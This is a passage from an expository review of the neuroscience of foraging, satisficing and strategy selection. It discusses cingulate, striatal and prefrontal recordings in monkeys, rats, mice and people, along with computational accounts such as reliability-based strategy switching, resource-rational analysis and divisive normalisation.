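Researchers looking for the neurons behind these decisions have focused on the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of each hemisphere's inner surface. In *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment*, Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011) recorded neurons there while monkeys repeatedly chose between staying with a shrinking reward and leaving for a new one after a delay. The neurons fired each time the monkey chose to stay, and their response grew with each choice until the monkey left.

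For any given travel time, the monkeys left when the response reached a fixed level. According to the review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, the neurons reached that level soonest in the patches the monkeys left earliest. When travel times were longer, the response grew more slowly and reached a higher level before the monkeys left. For example, a response that starts at 10 spikes per second and grows by 2 with each choice takes five choices to reach 20. If it grows by only 1.5 and has to reach 22, it takes eight. Both changes keep the monkey in the patch longer, as the theorem requires.

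These ramps resemble the ones in the parietal cortex during the moving-dots task, but they reflect growing reasons to leave rather than growing evidence about a stimulus. A fixed firing level at the moment of leaving does not show that the monkey left at the best time. If the monkey habitually stayed too long, the neurons would still reach their threshold, but too late.

It is also unclear where the brain combines reward and travel time. Ramakrishnan, Hayden and Platt (2019), in *Local field potentials in dorsal anterior cingulate sulcus reflect rewards*, examined slower voltage changes in the same region, which largely reflect incoming signals and activity at its synapses. These changes varied with the reward but not with the travel time. The cingulate neurons may therefore add travel time themselves, or they may receive it in a form too scattered for this method to detect.

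The strongest reason to doubt that these neurons control leaving comes from rats. *Rat anterior cingulate cortex continuously signals decision variables* (2022) reports that activity in the region closely matched the quantities in the marginal value theorem. Silencing the region with a drug greatly changed the rats' decisions and response times, yet they still followed the theorem's rule. The paper concludes that the region carries these signals for reasons unrelated to deciding when to leave. That is a bold conclusion from one species. The region may work differently in monkeys, and other areas may have taken over when it was silenced, as seems to happen with part of the parietal cortex. But if the rise to a threshold were the only mechanism for leaving, the rats should have stopped following the rule when the region was silenced.

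In mice, the decision to leave a patch may involve the striatum. *Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions* reports that neurons in the dorsomedial striatum switch abruptly from one level of activity to another, and that a mouse leaves once enough of them have switched. The mice used the rewards they received to time their exits, which is much simpler than comparing two rates. A published review of the work asks whether the switches measure time in the patch or just prepare the movement out of it.

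### Search value or difficulty in the human cingulate

Researchers have had a longer argument over brain scans of the same region in people. In 2012, Nils Kolling and his colleagues gave people a game that showed them a pair of possible prizes and a set of six others. Players could play for the pair or pay to swap it for two prizes drawn at random from the six, as often as they liked. Once they stopped searching, the game assigned a probability to each of their two prizes, and they chose which to gamble on. Cingulate activity rose with the value of searching relative to playing, and Kolling and his colleagues concluded that the region represents the value of looking elsewhere.

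Shenhav, Straccia and colleagues (2014), in *Anterior Cingulate Engagement in a Foraging Context Reflects Choice Difficulty*, argued that anterior cingulate activity reflected how hard the choice was. Kolling and colleagues had ruled this out because they assumed the choice was hardest when both options were worth the same number of points, and activity kept rising as the value of searching increased further. Shenhav and colleagues repeated the game with 15 people and found that they preferred to play what they had. The choice was hardest, with people evenly split and slowest to answer, when searching was clearly worth more points. Few trials had search values far above that level, so the value of searching and the difficulty of the choice rose together, with a correlation of 0.80.

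A second experiment, with 14 people, made difficulty and search value almost uncorrelated by including many trials in which searching was far better. If the region represents the value of searching, its activity should have been highest on those trials. Instead, it was highest when the choice was close and fell when either option was clearly better. When both difficulty and search value were in the same statistical model, only difficulty predicted activity.

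In a depleting patch, the two explanations are even harder to separate. Shenhav and colleagues point out that the best time to leave is when staying and leaving are equally good, so until then the choice gets harder as leaving becomes more attractive. The rise that Hayden and colleagues recorded could partly reflect this growing difficulty, and the monkeys left before the choice could become easy again. However, difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain why the neurons' firing peaked at a higher level when travel took longer.

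*Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, a reply defending the search-value account, objects that people played Shenhav and colleagues' version of the game badly. They searched on barely 80 per cent of trials even when searching was most valuable. The reply recommends more training and a balanced range of offers, so that people weigh all the relevant factors before researchers interpret their brain activity. This is a fair criticism of how well the task measured search decisions, but it does not explain why activity in the second experiment fell when searching became the easy choice.

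More recently, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* tried to reconcile the accounts using a simulated learner that plays a similar game after learning the average value of each environment and each gamble. Shenhav and colleagues had left open what a difficulty signal is for. It could come from neurons that compare the two values, or from neurons that detect a conflict and trigger more careful control.

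Neither answer would show whether people search as much as they should. A difficulty signal peaks at a person's own threshold, whether or not that threshold is a good one. Shenhav and colleagues fitted the preference for playing the pair on offer as an extra fixed amount, which they say could represent a hidden cost of searching. But their measure of relative value left out the points people lost with each search, and searching also delayed the prize. Some of the apparent reluctance to search may therefore be a reasonable response to these losses and delays, rather than contentment with a good enough option. The scan results held up when Shenhav and colleagues included the lost points, but that does not show how much of the preference remains unexplained.

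### Rank and acceptance in two eye-movement areas

Recording single neurons can show more precisely what the brain represents about an offer. In the preprint *Parallel basal ganglia and frontal cortical outputs differentially encode context-dependent evaluation*, Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka (2026) recorded from the SNr and the frontal eye field of three monkeys. Both areas send signals to the superior colliculus. In a related task from earlier work by Yoshida and Hikosaka, a monkey saw a background scene, then one object at a time. It accepted an object by looking at it and holding its gaze there. If it refused, a new object appeared, until it accepted one.

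In the newer task, the scene determined how each object ranked among the possible offers. For example, if one scene offers 1, 2 or 3 drops of juice and another offers 3, 4 or 5, three drops are the best offer in the first scene and the worst in the second. An object's rank explained the activity of SNr neurons better than the size of its reward did. Activity in the frontal eye field distinguished offers that the monkey accepted from those it refused, and also strongly represented the object's direction.

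Rank also outperformed a combined measure of an offer's acceptability that included rank, reward, scene and the value lost by waiting. To search well, an animal needs something like the combined measure, because rank alone does not determine whether to accept an offer. If offers of 1, 2 and 3 drops are equally likely, refusing 2 drops to look once more gives a one-in-three chance of gaining an extra drop. The animal should refuse if waiting for another look loses the equivalent of a tenth of a drop and accept if it loses the equivalent of half a drop, though 2 drops rank second in both cases. On this evidence, the SNr contributes an evaluation of the offer, and some other area has to account for the value lost by waiting.

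The yes-or-no signal in the frontal eye field doesn't show that the animal uses Simon's two-valued scale, because any animal that must accept or refuse needs such a signal at some stage, even one that calculates the optimal threshold. The boundary between the two responses would be informative only if researchers compared it with the best boundary for each waiting time.

Another preprint, *From optimality to reality*, describes the SNr differently. It reports that SNr activity in two monkeys represented the better target before a choice, even when the monkey then picked the worse one. During the choice, the activity represented the target the monkey actually selected. Information about the better option had reached the SNr on the trials with poor choices, so a lack of that information cannot explain them. This need not conflict with Yoshida and colleagues' result, since the SNr may represent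 different things in different tasks.

### Taking or refusing in the ventral striatum

*Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (Nejime, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examines the lower part of the striatum in a game with only two offers. Six objects stood for rewards from 0.12 to 0.42 millilitres in equal steps. A monkey saw one object and could take it by releasing a button. If it kept the button pressed, it had to accept whichever object came second. The second object appeared even when the monkey had already taken the first, so refusing probably added little or no time.

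If all the objects are equally likely, the second offer is worth 0.27 millilitres on average, so a monkey that wants as much juice as possible should take the top three objects and refuse the bottom three. The monkeys came close to this policy, but they sometimes refused the smallest of the top three rewards, 0.30 millilitres. Even a monkey that always refused it would lose little, getting about 0.310 millilitres per trial instead of the 0.315 it would get with the best policy.

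Nejime and colleagues recorded 125 neurons in two of the monkeys. Early in a decision, activity tended to reflect the value of the first object, and later it tended to reflect whether the monkey would take it. Value and choice are hard to tell apart in this task because monkeys almost always take the valuable objects. But on trials with 0.30 millilitres, some neurons fired differently depending on the choice even though the reward was the same. Only 7 of the 56 neurons that showed the later signal changed their firing when the monkey released the button without having to decide anything, so the signal was not simply a command to release the button.

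The researchers then passed a weak current through 56 sites while the monkeys considered the first object. The current made monkeys more likely to take the object at some sites and less likely at others, but it had a clear effect only when the reward was 0.30 millilitres. It did not noticeably change how quickly they released the button in the simple task. Using light to excite dopamine fibres in the same region also made monkeys more likely to take the object in some cases and less likely in others. The current could have had opposite effects because it excited more direct-pathway neurons at some sites and more indirect-pathway neurons at others. That explanation does not work well for dopamine, because its effects on both pathways should encourage the monkey to take the object.

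The stimulation shows that the ventral striatum can influence close decisions, but it does not show what standard the monkey applies. A monkey that takes any offer above 0.30 millilitres would take an offer of exactly 0.30 if stimulation made it seem like 0.33, or if stimulation lowered the standard to 0.27. Neither change would affect decisions about offers far from the standard, which matches the experiment.

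The monkeys may have changed their standard for accepting an object from trial to trial. They were slightly less likely to take the first object if the second object on the previous trial had been valuable. If the objects came in random order, the previous trial contained no useful information, and the best policy was to ignore it. The effect could come from an aspiration level that rises after good offers, or from a habit of tracking recent rewards, which helps when good offers come in runs. Few neurons in the ventral striatum reflected the previous object's value.

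Neither experiment shows whether the monkeys settled for a sufficient option. Nejime and colleagues kept the six rewards the same, so their monkeys' threshold could have reflected a fixed standard, a noisy learned optimum, or a mild taste for gambling. Yoshida and colleagues varied the context and took waiting time into account, but they analysed which quantity best explained neural activity and did not compare the monkeys' acceptance thresholds with the optimal ones.

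A small change to the task with six objects could test whether a monkey maximises juice or accepts any satisfactory offer. If the two largest rewards rose from 0.36 and 0.42 millilitres to 0.54 and 0.66, the second offer would be worth 0.34 on average. A monkey that maximises juice should then start refusing 0.30 millilitres, but one that already found 0.30 satisfactory should keep accepting it, because satisfactory offers would be no more common than before. Recording from the SNr and the frontal eye field at the same time would show how each area responds. SNr activity for the 0.30-millilitre object should stay the same if it follows rank alone, because the object would still rank third from the top. Activity in the frontal eye field should switch from acceptance to refusal only in a monkey that has raised its threshold.

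## Selecting a strategy in the prefrontal cortex

A monkey that accepts or refuses juice already knows how its task works. Outside the laboratory, the rules can change without warning, and an animal then has to decide whether to keep its current strategy, return to an older one or work out a new one. In people, these decisions depend heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

Psychologists call a strategy that is active in the mind a task set. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, divide it into three internal models. A selective model links each situation to an action, a predictive model predicts the outcome, and a contextual model records the cues present when the strategy works. For example, Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, describe a lottery ticket seller who might learn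 one sales pitch for young people and another for older people. Each pitch includes things to say, a response to expect and a type of customer it suits.

Strategies are harder to judge than movements because even a good strategy sometimes fails. A single refusal, for example, is weak evidence against a sales pitch. The set of possible strategies is also not fixed. The best one may be one that the seller has never tried, and no channel in the brain can yet signal for it to be selected.

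### Keep, switch or create

Collins and Koechlin's algorithm relies on reliability, the probability that a strategy fits the current situation. It also estimates the probability that none of the strategies it is monitoring fits. Suppose that the current strategy has a reliability of 0.9 and predicts success nine times out of ten. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of an unfamiliar situation, in which the algorithm treats success and failure as equally likely. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

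new reliability = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.64

A second failure lowers it to 0.26. The full algorithm also allows for the chance that the situation has changed since the last trial.

A strategy stays in control as long as its reliability is above 0.5, so here it would take two failures to displace it. The algorithm also updates the reliability of two or three alternatives in parallel. If one of them rises above 0.5, it takes over. If no strategy is above 0.5, the algorithm creates a new one.

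| Current strategy | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | None fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Keep the current strategy |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Switch to alternative 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Create a new strategy |

In the bottom row, the current strategy is still more likely to fit than either alternative, but the algorithm abandons it because it probably doesn't fit.

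The algorithm creates the new strategy by blending all the strategies in long-term memory, with some randomness and with more weight on those that suit the present cues. The new strategy's reliability starts at a third or less, so it controls behaviour provisionally while it learns from the results. The algorithm keeps it if its reliability passes 0.5 before that of any older strategy, and discards it if an older strategy passes 0.5 first. When there are too many strategies to monitor, the algorithm stops monitoring the one that has gone unused for longest but keeps it in long-term memory.

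### Three digits and four buttons

Collins and Koechlin tested the algorithm on 22 people who saw one of three digits at a time and pressed one of four buttons. For each digit, one button brought a positive signal and money 90 per cent of the time, and the others did so 10 per cent of the time. After 36 to 54 trials, the correct buttons for all three digits changed without warning. In one session, nearly every change introduced a new set of pairings, while in the other the same three sets recurred.

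After a change, people went from about 2 per cent correct to about 90 per cent within some 30 trials, and they improved faster when the sets of digit-response pairings recurred. They evidently retrieved a whole set at once. Remembering each pairing separately could explain the faster improvement, but not why, early in a recurring set, one rewarded response made people more likely to answer correctly on the next trial even when the digit was different. Success with a 1 should not help with a 5 unless the two pairings are stored together.

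The researchers compared their algorithm with simpler versions. One learned a single strategy by trial and error, one could not create new strategies, and one created them without probation. The full algorithm predicted people's choices best. When fitted to those choices, none of the simpler versions reproduced the difference between recurring and new sets.

The model fit best with people monitoring 3.3 strategies on average. That number could have reflected the three recurring sets, so Collins and Koechlin also fitted the model to the session with only new sets, which gave 3.4. They then tested 30 more people with four recurring sets and again got 3.4. These people did no better than people facing new sets, perhaps because four sets were too many to keep track of.

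In another experiment, with 49 people, the colour of the digits indicated which set applied. When familiar sets came back in new colours, people still learned them faster than new sets, so they had not simply memorised a button for each combination of digit and colour.

These averages include participants who differed greatly. About a third could not recall the three sets afterwards, and they learned recurring sets no faster than new ones. In the model, they differed from the others only in a stronger tendency to keep a strategy they had just created. This tendency was not always a disadvantage, because in the experiment with coloured digits they learned new sets faster than the other participants.

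People's behaviour can change without their switching to a different stored strategy. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, make this point about choices between objects with several features. Suppose a buyer compares two diamonds on size, colour and cut, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The larger diamond wins by 4 to 3 even if the smaller one is better in both colour and cut, as if the buyer had looked only at size. If the weights become 4, 3 and 2, the smaller diamond wins by 5 to 4. Only the weights have changed, although the buyer seems to have switched from a shortcut to a thorough comparison. The digit task is harder to explain this way, because a single success helped people recover a whole set of arbitrary pairings.

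### Brain activity when a strategy fails

Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014), in *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*, looked for the steps of the algorithm in brain scans. The task resembled a code-breaking game with coloured pegs in which the hidden code could change without notice, according to a press release from Inserm, the French medical research institute. The most informative moments were those when a person created, confirmed or rejected a strategy. Koechlin said in an interview that these occurred only about 30 times in 1,500 trials, close to the minimum that brain imaging can detect (Medical Xpress, *Upfront and personal*, 2014). The researchers therefore tested 40 people in two sessions each, about twice the usual numbers.

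Donoso and colleagues found two networks. In one, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of each hemisphere, tracked the reliability of the current strategy, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up, responded when that strategy became unreliable. In the other, the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, tracked the reliability of two or three alternatives, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side, responded when one of these became reliable enough to use. The ventral striatum responded when a new strategy proved reliable.

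This division of labour matches the algorithm closely, but the match depends on the model. Nobody can observe when a person gives up on a strategy, so the researchers had to infer it from the fitted model. The scans also cannot show whether a region calculates reliability or receives the result from elsewhere.

Shenhav and colleagues' criticism of the search-value account could apply here too. People are most uncertain about whether to keep a strategy when its reliability is near 0.5, so activity in the dorsomedial cortex might reflect difficulty. However, a pure difficulty signal should appear whether reliability rises or falls past 0.5. Donoso and colleagues linked rises and falls to different regions, which favours their interpretation.

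Later work supports parts of this account. Institut du Cerveau's *Neural mechanisms resolving exploitation-exploration dilemmas in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2020) reports that activity in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, recorded with electrodes inside people's brains, again tracked the reliability of the ongoing plan. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* reports reliability signals in the lateral prefrontal cortex for two ways of learning, one that uses a model of the environment and one that relies on past rewards alone. Activity there most closely followed whichever was more reliable at the time. This suggests that the brain compares the two, whereas Collins and Koechlin's algorithm tests each strategy against a fixed standard. The studies measured the reliability of different things, so both accounts could be right.

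Koechlin (2014), in *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, suggests that only humans can monitor strategies they are not using, because the outer part of the frontopolar cortex apparently has no counterpart in monkeys. In his theory, rodents change strategy only after seeing the results of their actions, while monkeys can also change in response to cues before they act. The argument that this monitoring is unique to humans relies heavily on anatomy, and a direct comparison of humans and monkeys on recurring sets of rules would be stronger evidence.

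### Satisficing on reliability

Collins and Koechlin describe the 0.5 standard as "satisficing". A strategy that passes it stays in control even if it isn't the best one in memory, and the algorithm evaluates only a few alternatives.

This standard differs from Simon's aspiration level, which several offers can pass, so the first to pass may not be the best. Only one strategy can have a probability above 0.5 of fitting the situation, because the probabilities for different strategies cannot add up to more than 1. If the estimates are accurate, a strategy that passes is therefore the one most likely to fit. The algorithm departs from picking the most reliable strategy only when none passes, as in the bottom row of the table.

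The most reliable strategy may still be a poor one, because reliability measures how well a strategy predicts outcomes, not how good they are. An angler who expects two fish a day at one end of a lake, and catches two, has a reliable strategy even if the other end would yield ten. Within a strategy, the algorithm learns which actions bring the most reward, but this helps the angler only if the learning includes trying the other end of the lake.

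The algorithm also approximates a statistical method called a Dirichlet process mixture, which sorts observations into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. Here, each group is a situation that calls for its own strategy. An ideal learner would use each new observation to reconsider which past episodes belonged to the same situation. There are 5 ways to group three episodes, 115,975 ways to group ten and about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to group the 25 in one of Collins and Koechlin's sessions.

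No brain could examine every possible grouping. The algorithm can still add new groups, but it reconsiders only the newest one, during its probation. Koechlin describes the simpler versions he attributes to rodents and monkeys as optimal within their limits, and the human version as closer to the ideal.

People came close to the best performance this kind of algorithm allows. They were correct on 77 per cent of trials, while the algorithm reached 80 per cent with its settings tuned for the task. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so people achieved about 95 per cent of the tuned algorithm's improvement over guessing. An ideal learner might do better than the tuned algorithm. People also held on to new strategies more than the tuned algorithm did.

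If people weighed the benefit of monitoring another strategy against the effort, the experiment with four recurring sets should have given them more reason to monitor a fourth strategy. The average number they monitored did not rise, which suggests a fixed limit, although monitoring a fourth might have taken too much effort. The algorithm takes the limit as given, so its success does not show that the limit is a good compromise.

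Even a person who identifies the situation correctly may not make the best choice. Soltani and Koechlin cite evidence that people and monkeys often add the probability of a reward to its size when they should multiply them. For example, a 90 per cent chance of 20 points is worth 18 points on average, and a 50 per cent chance of 50 points is worth 25. Someone who adds the probability to the points, counted as a share of 100, scores the first option 1.1 and the second 1.0, and so picks the worse one. Noise in the inference can also cause errors.

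### Gating a thought like a movement

Working memory, the brain's store for information it is using, has to hold a strategy steady against distractions and replace it promptly when it fails. In the 2000s, Randall O'Reilly, Michael Frank and others developed the idea that the basal ganglia manage this the same way they release movements. The basal ganglia form loops with the prefrontal cortex as well as with motor areas. In this proposal, prefrontal neurons excite one another to keep a rule such as "sort by colour" active until the direct pathway disinhibits the thalamus, which allows "sort by shape" to replace it. In Koechlin's theory, the striatum has a related role, filtering out strategies that are not in use, and the cingulate cortex lifts this filter when stored strategies have to blend into a new one.

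*Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, a 2025 preprint by Cho, Bolkan and colleagues, tests an assumption that makes this proposal plausible: that the direct pathway activates the cortex in each loop and the indirect pathway inhibits it. Mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze while visual cues flashed on both walls. After a delay, they earned a reward by turning to the side that had shown more cues. On 10 to 20 per cent of trials, the researchers used light to silence one of the two pathways in the dorsomedial striatum of one hemisphere while the cues appeared. They recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex in the same hemisphere, with six mice for each pathway.

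During the task, silencing either pathway made some cingulate neurons fire more and others fire less. Silencing the indirect pathway made 117 of 1,698 neurons fire more and 78 fire less. Silencing the direct pathway made 73 of 1,174 fire more and 64 fire less, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results did not match the prediction that silencing the direct pathway would reduce cingulate activity and silencing the indirect pathway would increase it.

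The pathways did have opposite effects on neurons whose firing tracked the balance of cues. Cho and colleagues summarised these neurons' activity along a decision axis, the weighted combination of firing rates that best indicated which side had more cues and how many more. Silencing the indirect pathway shifted activity along this axis as if there had been more cues on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, and silencing the direct pathway shifted it the other way. Such a shift can occur without changing the average firing rate. For example, if neurons that favour left and neurons that favour right both fire at 10 spikes per second, a change to 12 and 8 shifts activity towards left but leaves the average at 10.

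Other cingulate activity changed much less. Neurons that reflected the mouse's choice rather than the evidence responded only weakly, and the main pattern of activity, which followed the mouse's progress through the maze, barely changed. The two kinds of silencing also biased the mice's turns in opposite directions, though the preprint is inconsistent about which favoured which side.

These results count against the idea that the striatum turns the whole cortex up or down. They are also hard to explain with a simple gate. If silencing the direct pathway kept a gate shut, new cues should have had less influence whichever side they were on, and the memory of the evidence should have weakened rather than shifted to one side. But the researchers silenced only one hemisphere, and a gate there might mainly admit cues from the opposite side. A more selective gate, with separate channels for left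 and right evidence, could also produce the shift, though it would still be unclear why silencing neurons regardless of the side they favoured had such a specific effect.

The mice in Cho and colleagues' experiment always followed the same rule, so it tests control over the memory of evidence, not the choice of a strategy. In a closer test, researchers would silence the direct pathway on both sides just as a task switched between two rules. If the pathway opens a gate, the mouse should stay with the old rule, whichever it was. If the pathway pushes the cortex along an axis between the rules, the mouse should lean towards the same rule after every change.

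### A rat with eight states

Some behaviour that looks like careful updating of beliefs may need much less computation. Ito and Doya (2015), in *Parallel Representation of Value-Based and Finite State-Based Strategies*, analysed 34,459 choices by seven rats that poked their noses into a left or right hole for food. In some blocks of trials, one hole gave food with a probability of 90 per cent and the other with 50 per cent. In other blocks, the probabilities were 50 and 10 per cent. The probabilities changed once a rat had chosen the better hole on 80 per cent of its last 20 choices.

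Most models of such tasks assume that the rat learns a value for each hole, which is a running estimate of how rewarding it is, and usually picks the hole with the higher value. Ito and Doya compared this with a finite-state strategy, in which the rat is always in one of a few internal states. Each state has its own probability of going left, and the choice and its result determine the next state. The simplest example is "win-stay, lose-switch", which needs only two states.

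The researchers fitted each model to about half of the data and used it to predict the other half. A model with four states predicted better than the best value-learning model, and one with eight states predicted best. When the models generated choices on their own, only the eight-state model matched the rats on all six measures of behaviour that the researchers checked.

In one state of the four-state version, the rat believes that left is better and goes left 88 per cent of the time. If it gets no reward there, it has a 48 per cent chance of entering a state of doubt, in which it usually tries the right. If the right is rewarded, the rat often comes to believe that right is better. If not, it goes back to favouring the left. This resembles the probation in Collins and Koechlin's algorithm, but it does not require the rat to calculate reliability.

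The models with six and eight states also contained a group of states that amounted to win-stay, lose-switch, a rule that works better in richer blocks. When the holes deliver pellets with probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent, a rat that always follows the rule gets 0.83 pellets per trial in the long run, or 93 per cent of what it would get by always choosing the better hole. When the probabilities are 50 and 10 per cent, it gets 0.36, or 71 per cent, because it often leaves the better hole after unrewarded trials. In an example session, the rat was mostly in these states during the richer blocks, according to the fitted model.

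Neurons in the striatum carried signals for both kinds of strategy. In the half-second before the rat entered a hole, 25 of 112 neurons in the dorsomedial striatum reflected only the finite-state model's variables, 10 reflected only learned values and 8 reflected both. Ito and Doya suggest the brain runs the two strategies in parallel. They speculate that value learning guides the rat early in training, and that a finite-state procedure then copies the resulting behaviour and takes over, somewhat like a habit. They did not test this, and neural signals for value do not show that value affected these choices.

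Ito and Doya note that a simple finite-state strategy like this can represent optimal behaviour when an animal cannot observe the true state of its environment. But they chose the model's settings to imitate the rats rather than to earn the most food, so a good fit does not show how well the rats did. That could be judged by calculating how much food the best eight-state strategy would earn in the same blocks. If the rats earned almost as much, they would be close to optimal for an animal with so little memory.

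## How computing cost, noise and habit explain choices that fall short of the best

Satisficing is only one explanation for a choice that falls short of the best. A rat with only eight internal states may collect less food than it could with a better memory, but it has not necessarily settled for less. The monkeys that earned about 98 per cent of the maximum juice may have been content with that much, or something may have kept them from earning more. A better choice might take more computing than it is worth, the brain might compute imprecisely, or the animal might be repeating a solution that used to work well. For each cause, the table gives a change to the task that should help to reveal it.

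| Cause of the shortfall | Change to the task | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Improve the best options while the usual one stays good enough | The animal keeps taking the usual one |
| Computing cost | Raise the reward for accuracy, or make thinking easier | Choices improve |
| Noise | Present exactly the same problem twice | The answers sometimes differ |
| Habit | Make the usual solution wasteful | The animal keeps using it |

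The causes can also combine. A habit saves computing, for example, and an animal may tolerate noise because greater precision takes too much energy.

### Reward minus the cost of computing

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic, or simple procedure, for a single decision. Among all the heuristics that a particular brain can carry out, it is the one with the highest value of

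expected value of the result − expected cost of computing

The computing cost of a heuristic depends on how long it takes, how much of the brain's capacity it uses, and what else the brain could have done with that capacity. Suppose a heuristic takes one second and finds an option worth 8 points on average, while a careful comparison takes six seconds and finds one worth 10. If each second of thought subtracts 0.2 points, the comparison is better, by 8.8 points to 7.8. If each second subtracts 0.5 points, the heuristic is better, by 7.5 to 7. Careful comparison therefore makes more sense for an idle person than for a busy one, who has other uses for the time.

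Lieder and Griffiths do not think people do this calculation, because working out how best to decide can be harder than the decision itself. They propose that evolution, development and learning have already found good heuristics, which people apply. Satisficing can be one of these heuristics, as in the earlier example where every look at an offer had a cost.

Lieder and Griffiths defend this approach mainly as a method. Infinitely many mental processes could produce the same behaviour, so researchers need a way to narrow them down. Known limits on memory and speed leave too many candidates, and classical rationality ignores those limits, so Lieder and Griffiths combine the two. A researcher specifies the problem, lists the operations the mind can perform and the computing cost of each, derives the best procedure, and tests it against people's behaviour.

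A penalty on mental computation can produce specific errors as well as a general loss of accuracy. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* examines a penalty that grows with the precision of a belief. The belief that best balances accuracy against this penalty is a flattened version of the correct one, with the odds raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 1, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. Because the flattening happens again after each observation, old evidence fades and recent events have too much influence.

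Someone who thinks the world keeps changing will also discount old evidence, even if thinking takes no effort, and the paper acknowledges that the two explanations can look alike. Giving people a second task at the same time might distinguish the explanations. It should make old evidence fade faster if the evidence fades because precise beliefs take effort, but not if it fades because people believe the world is changing.

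*Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021) also considers a cost on unpredictability, and derives both biases and variability from the trade-off between costs and good inference. Variable choices alone therefore do not show that the brain is noisy.

### Values that depend on the other options

A neuron can fire only so fast, which limits how finely it can represent value. If it had to use one fixed scale for everything from a crumb to a feast, most everyday differences would be tiny. In divisive normalisation, each option's value is divided by the total value of the options on offer. A simple version is

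activity for an option = 100 × its value / total value of all the options

| Values of A, B and C | Activity for A | Activity for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100, 80, 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 10, 8, 7 | 40 | 32 | 8 |

As the middle row shows, the benefit is that the same neurons can compare rewards ten times as large without firing any faster. But when C improves from 2 to 7, the gap between A and B shrinks. If the noise stays the same, the animal will pick B over A more often, although C has no bearing on which of them is better. In *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013) derive the general prediction that the number and value of the options can make choices more random and less likely to favour the better option.

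There is good evidence that some neurons represent relative value. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011) found in *Reward-value based gain control* that neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area encode the value of an eye movement relative to the alternatives. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that a frontal area also represents normalised values, and that these depend on whether the animal is free to choose.

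In *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) tested the effect of normalisation on behaviour. Monkeys chose among targets that gave different amounts of juice, and people chose among snack foods. As the least valuable of three options improved, both groups became worse at picking the better of the other two, as normalisation predicts.

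This result has not held up well. In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce the effect when they repeated the human experiment, or find it in a second experiment that tracked people's eyes. A more valuable third option did attract people's gaze, so attention could explain some effects that look like normalisation. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that divisive normalisation is a poor account of the values people learn by trial and error. However, *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* found that the randomness of choices depended on the values of recent options, and explained this with a form of normalisation that extends over time.

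The neural and behavioural findings can be compatible. A smaller gap causes more mistakes only if the noise does not shrink in proportion. A gap of 8 with noise of 8 is as easy to detect as a gap of 10 with noise of 10. Parietal neurons could therefore normalise values without making choices noticeably worse.

### Errors in combining the evidence

Suppose a person sees a series of striped patterns, tilted at different angles, and has to decide which of several categories they came from. Each tilt is a weak clue. The person might misperceive a tilt (a sensory error), make a small mistake when adding its evidence to the total (an inference error), or reach the right conclusion and still give the wrong answer (a selection error). Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, measured how much each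 type of error contributes to suboptimal choices.

The review *Noise in Cognition* explains how such a task can separate selection noise from inference noise by varying the number of clues and the number of possible answers. Selection noise enters once, at the end, while inference noise enters with each clue. In this made-up example, each clue adds half a unit of evidence for the right answer.

| Clues | Total evidence | Noise, if it enters only at the end | Noise, if it enters with each clue |
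|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Extra clues help less when the inference is noisy. With 16 clues, the evidence is four times as large as the noise if the noise enters only at the end, but only twice as large if it enters with each clue. Sensory errors also accumulate from clue to clue, but a misperceived tilt changes the evidence for all possible answers in a correlated way, whereas an inference error affects each answer separately. Varying the number of possible answers therefore helps distinguish the two kinds of error.

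Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues found that sensory and selection errors could not explain people's performance, and that imperfect inference caused most of the shortfall. This imperfection was mostly imprecision rather than consistent bias. Showing people the same series twice can distinguish the two, because someone with a consistent bias should repeat their mistake, while someone who is imprecise may give a different answer.

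Without such repeats, a fixed but faulty rule can easily be mistaken for noise. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that faulty inference is a major source of the variability that many models attribute to noise in the brain. For example, a person who always gives the first clue double weight will look erratic to an experimenter who compares trials with the same average tilt. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends fitting both optimal and simpler rules, each with and without imprecision. Evidence that people use the optimal rule is not enough to call their behaviour optimal, because they must also apply it without imprecision.

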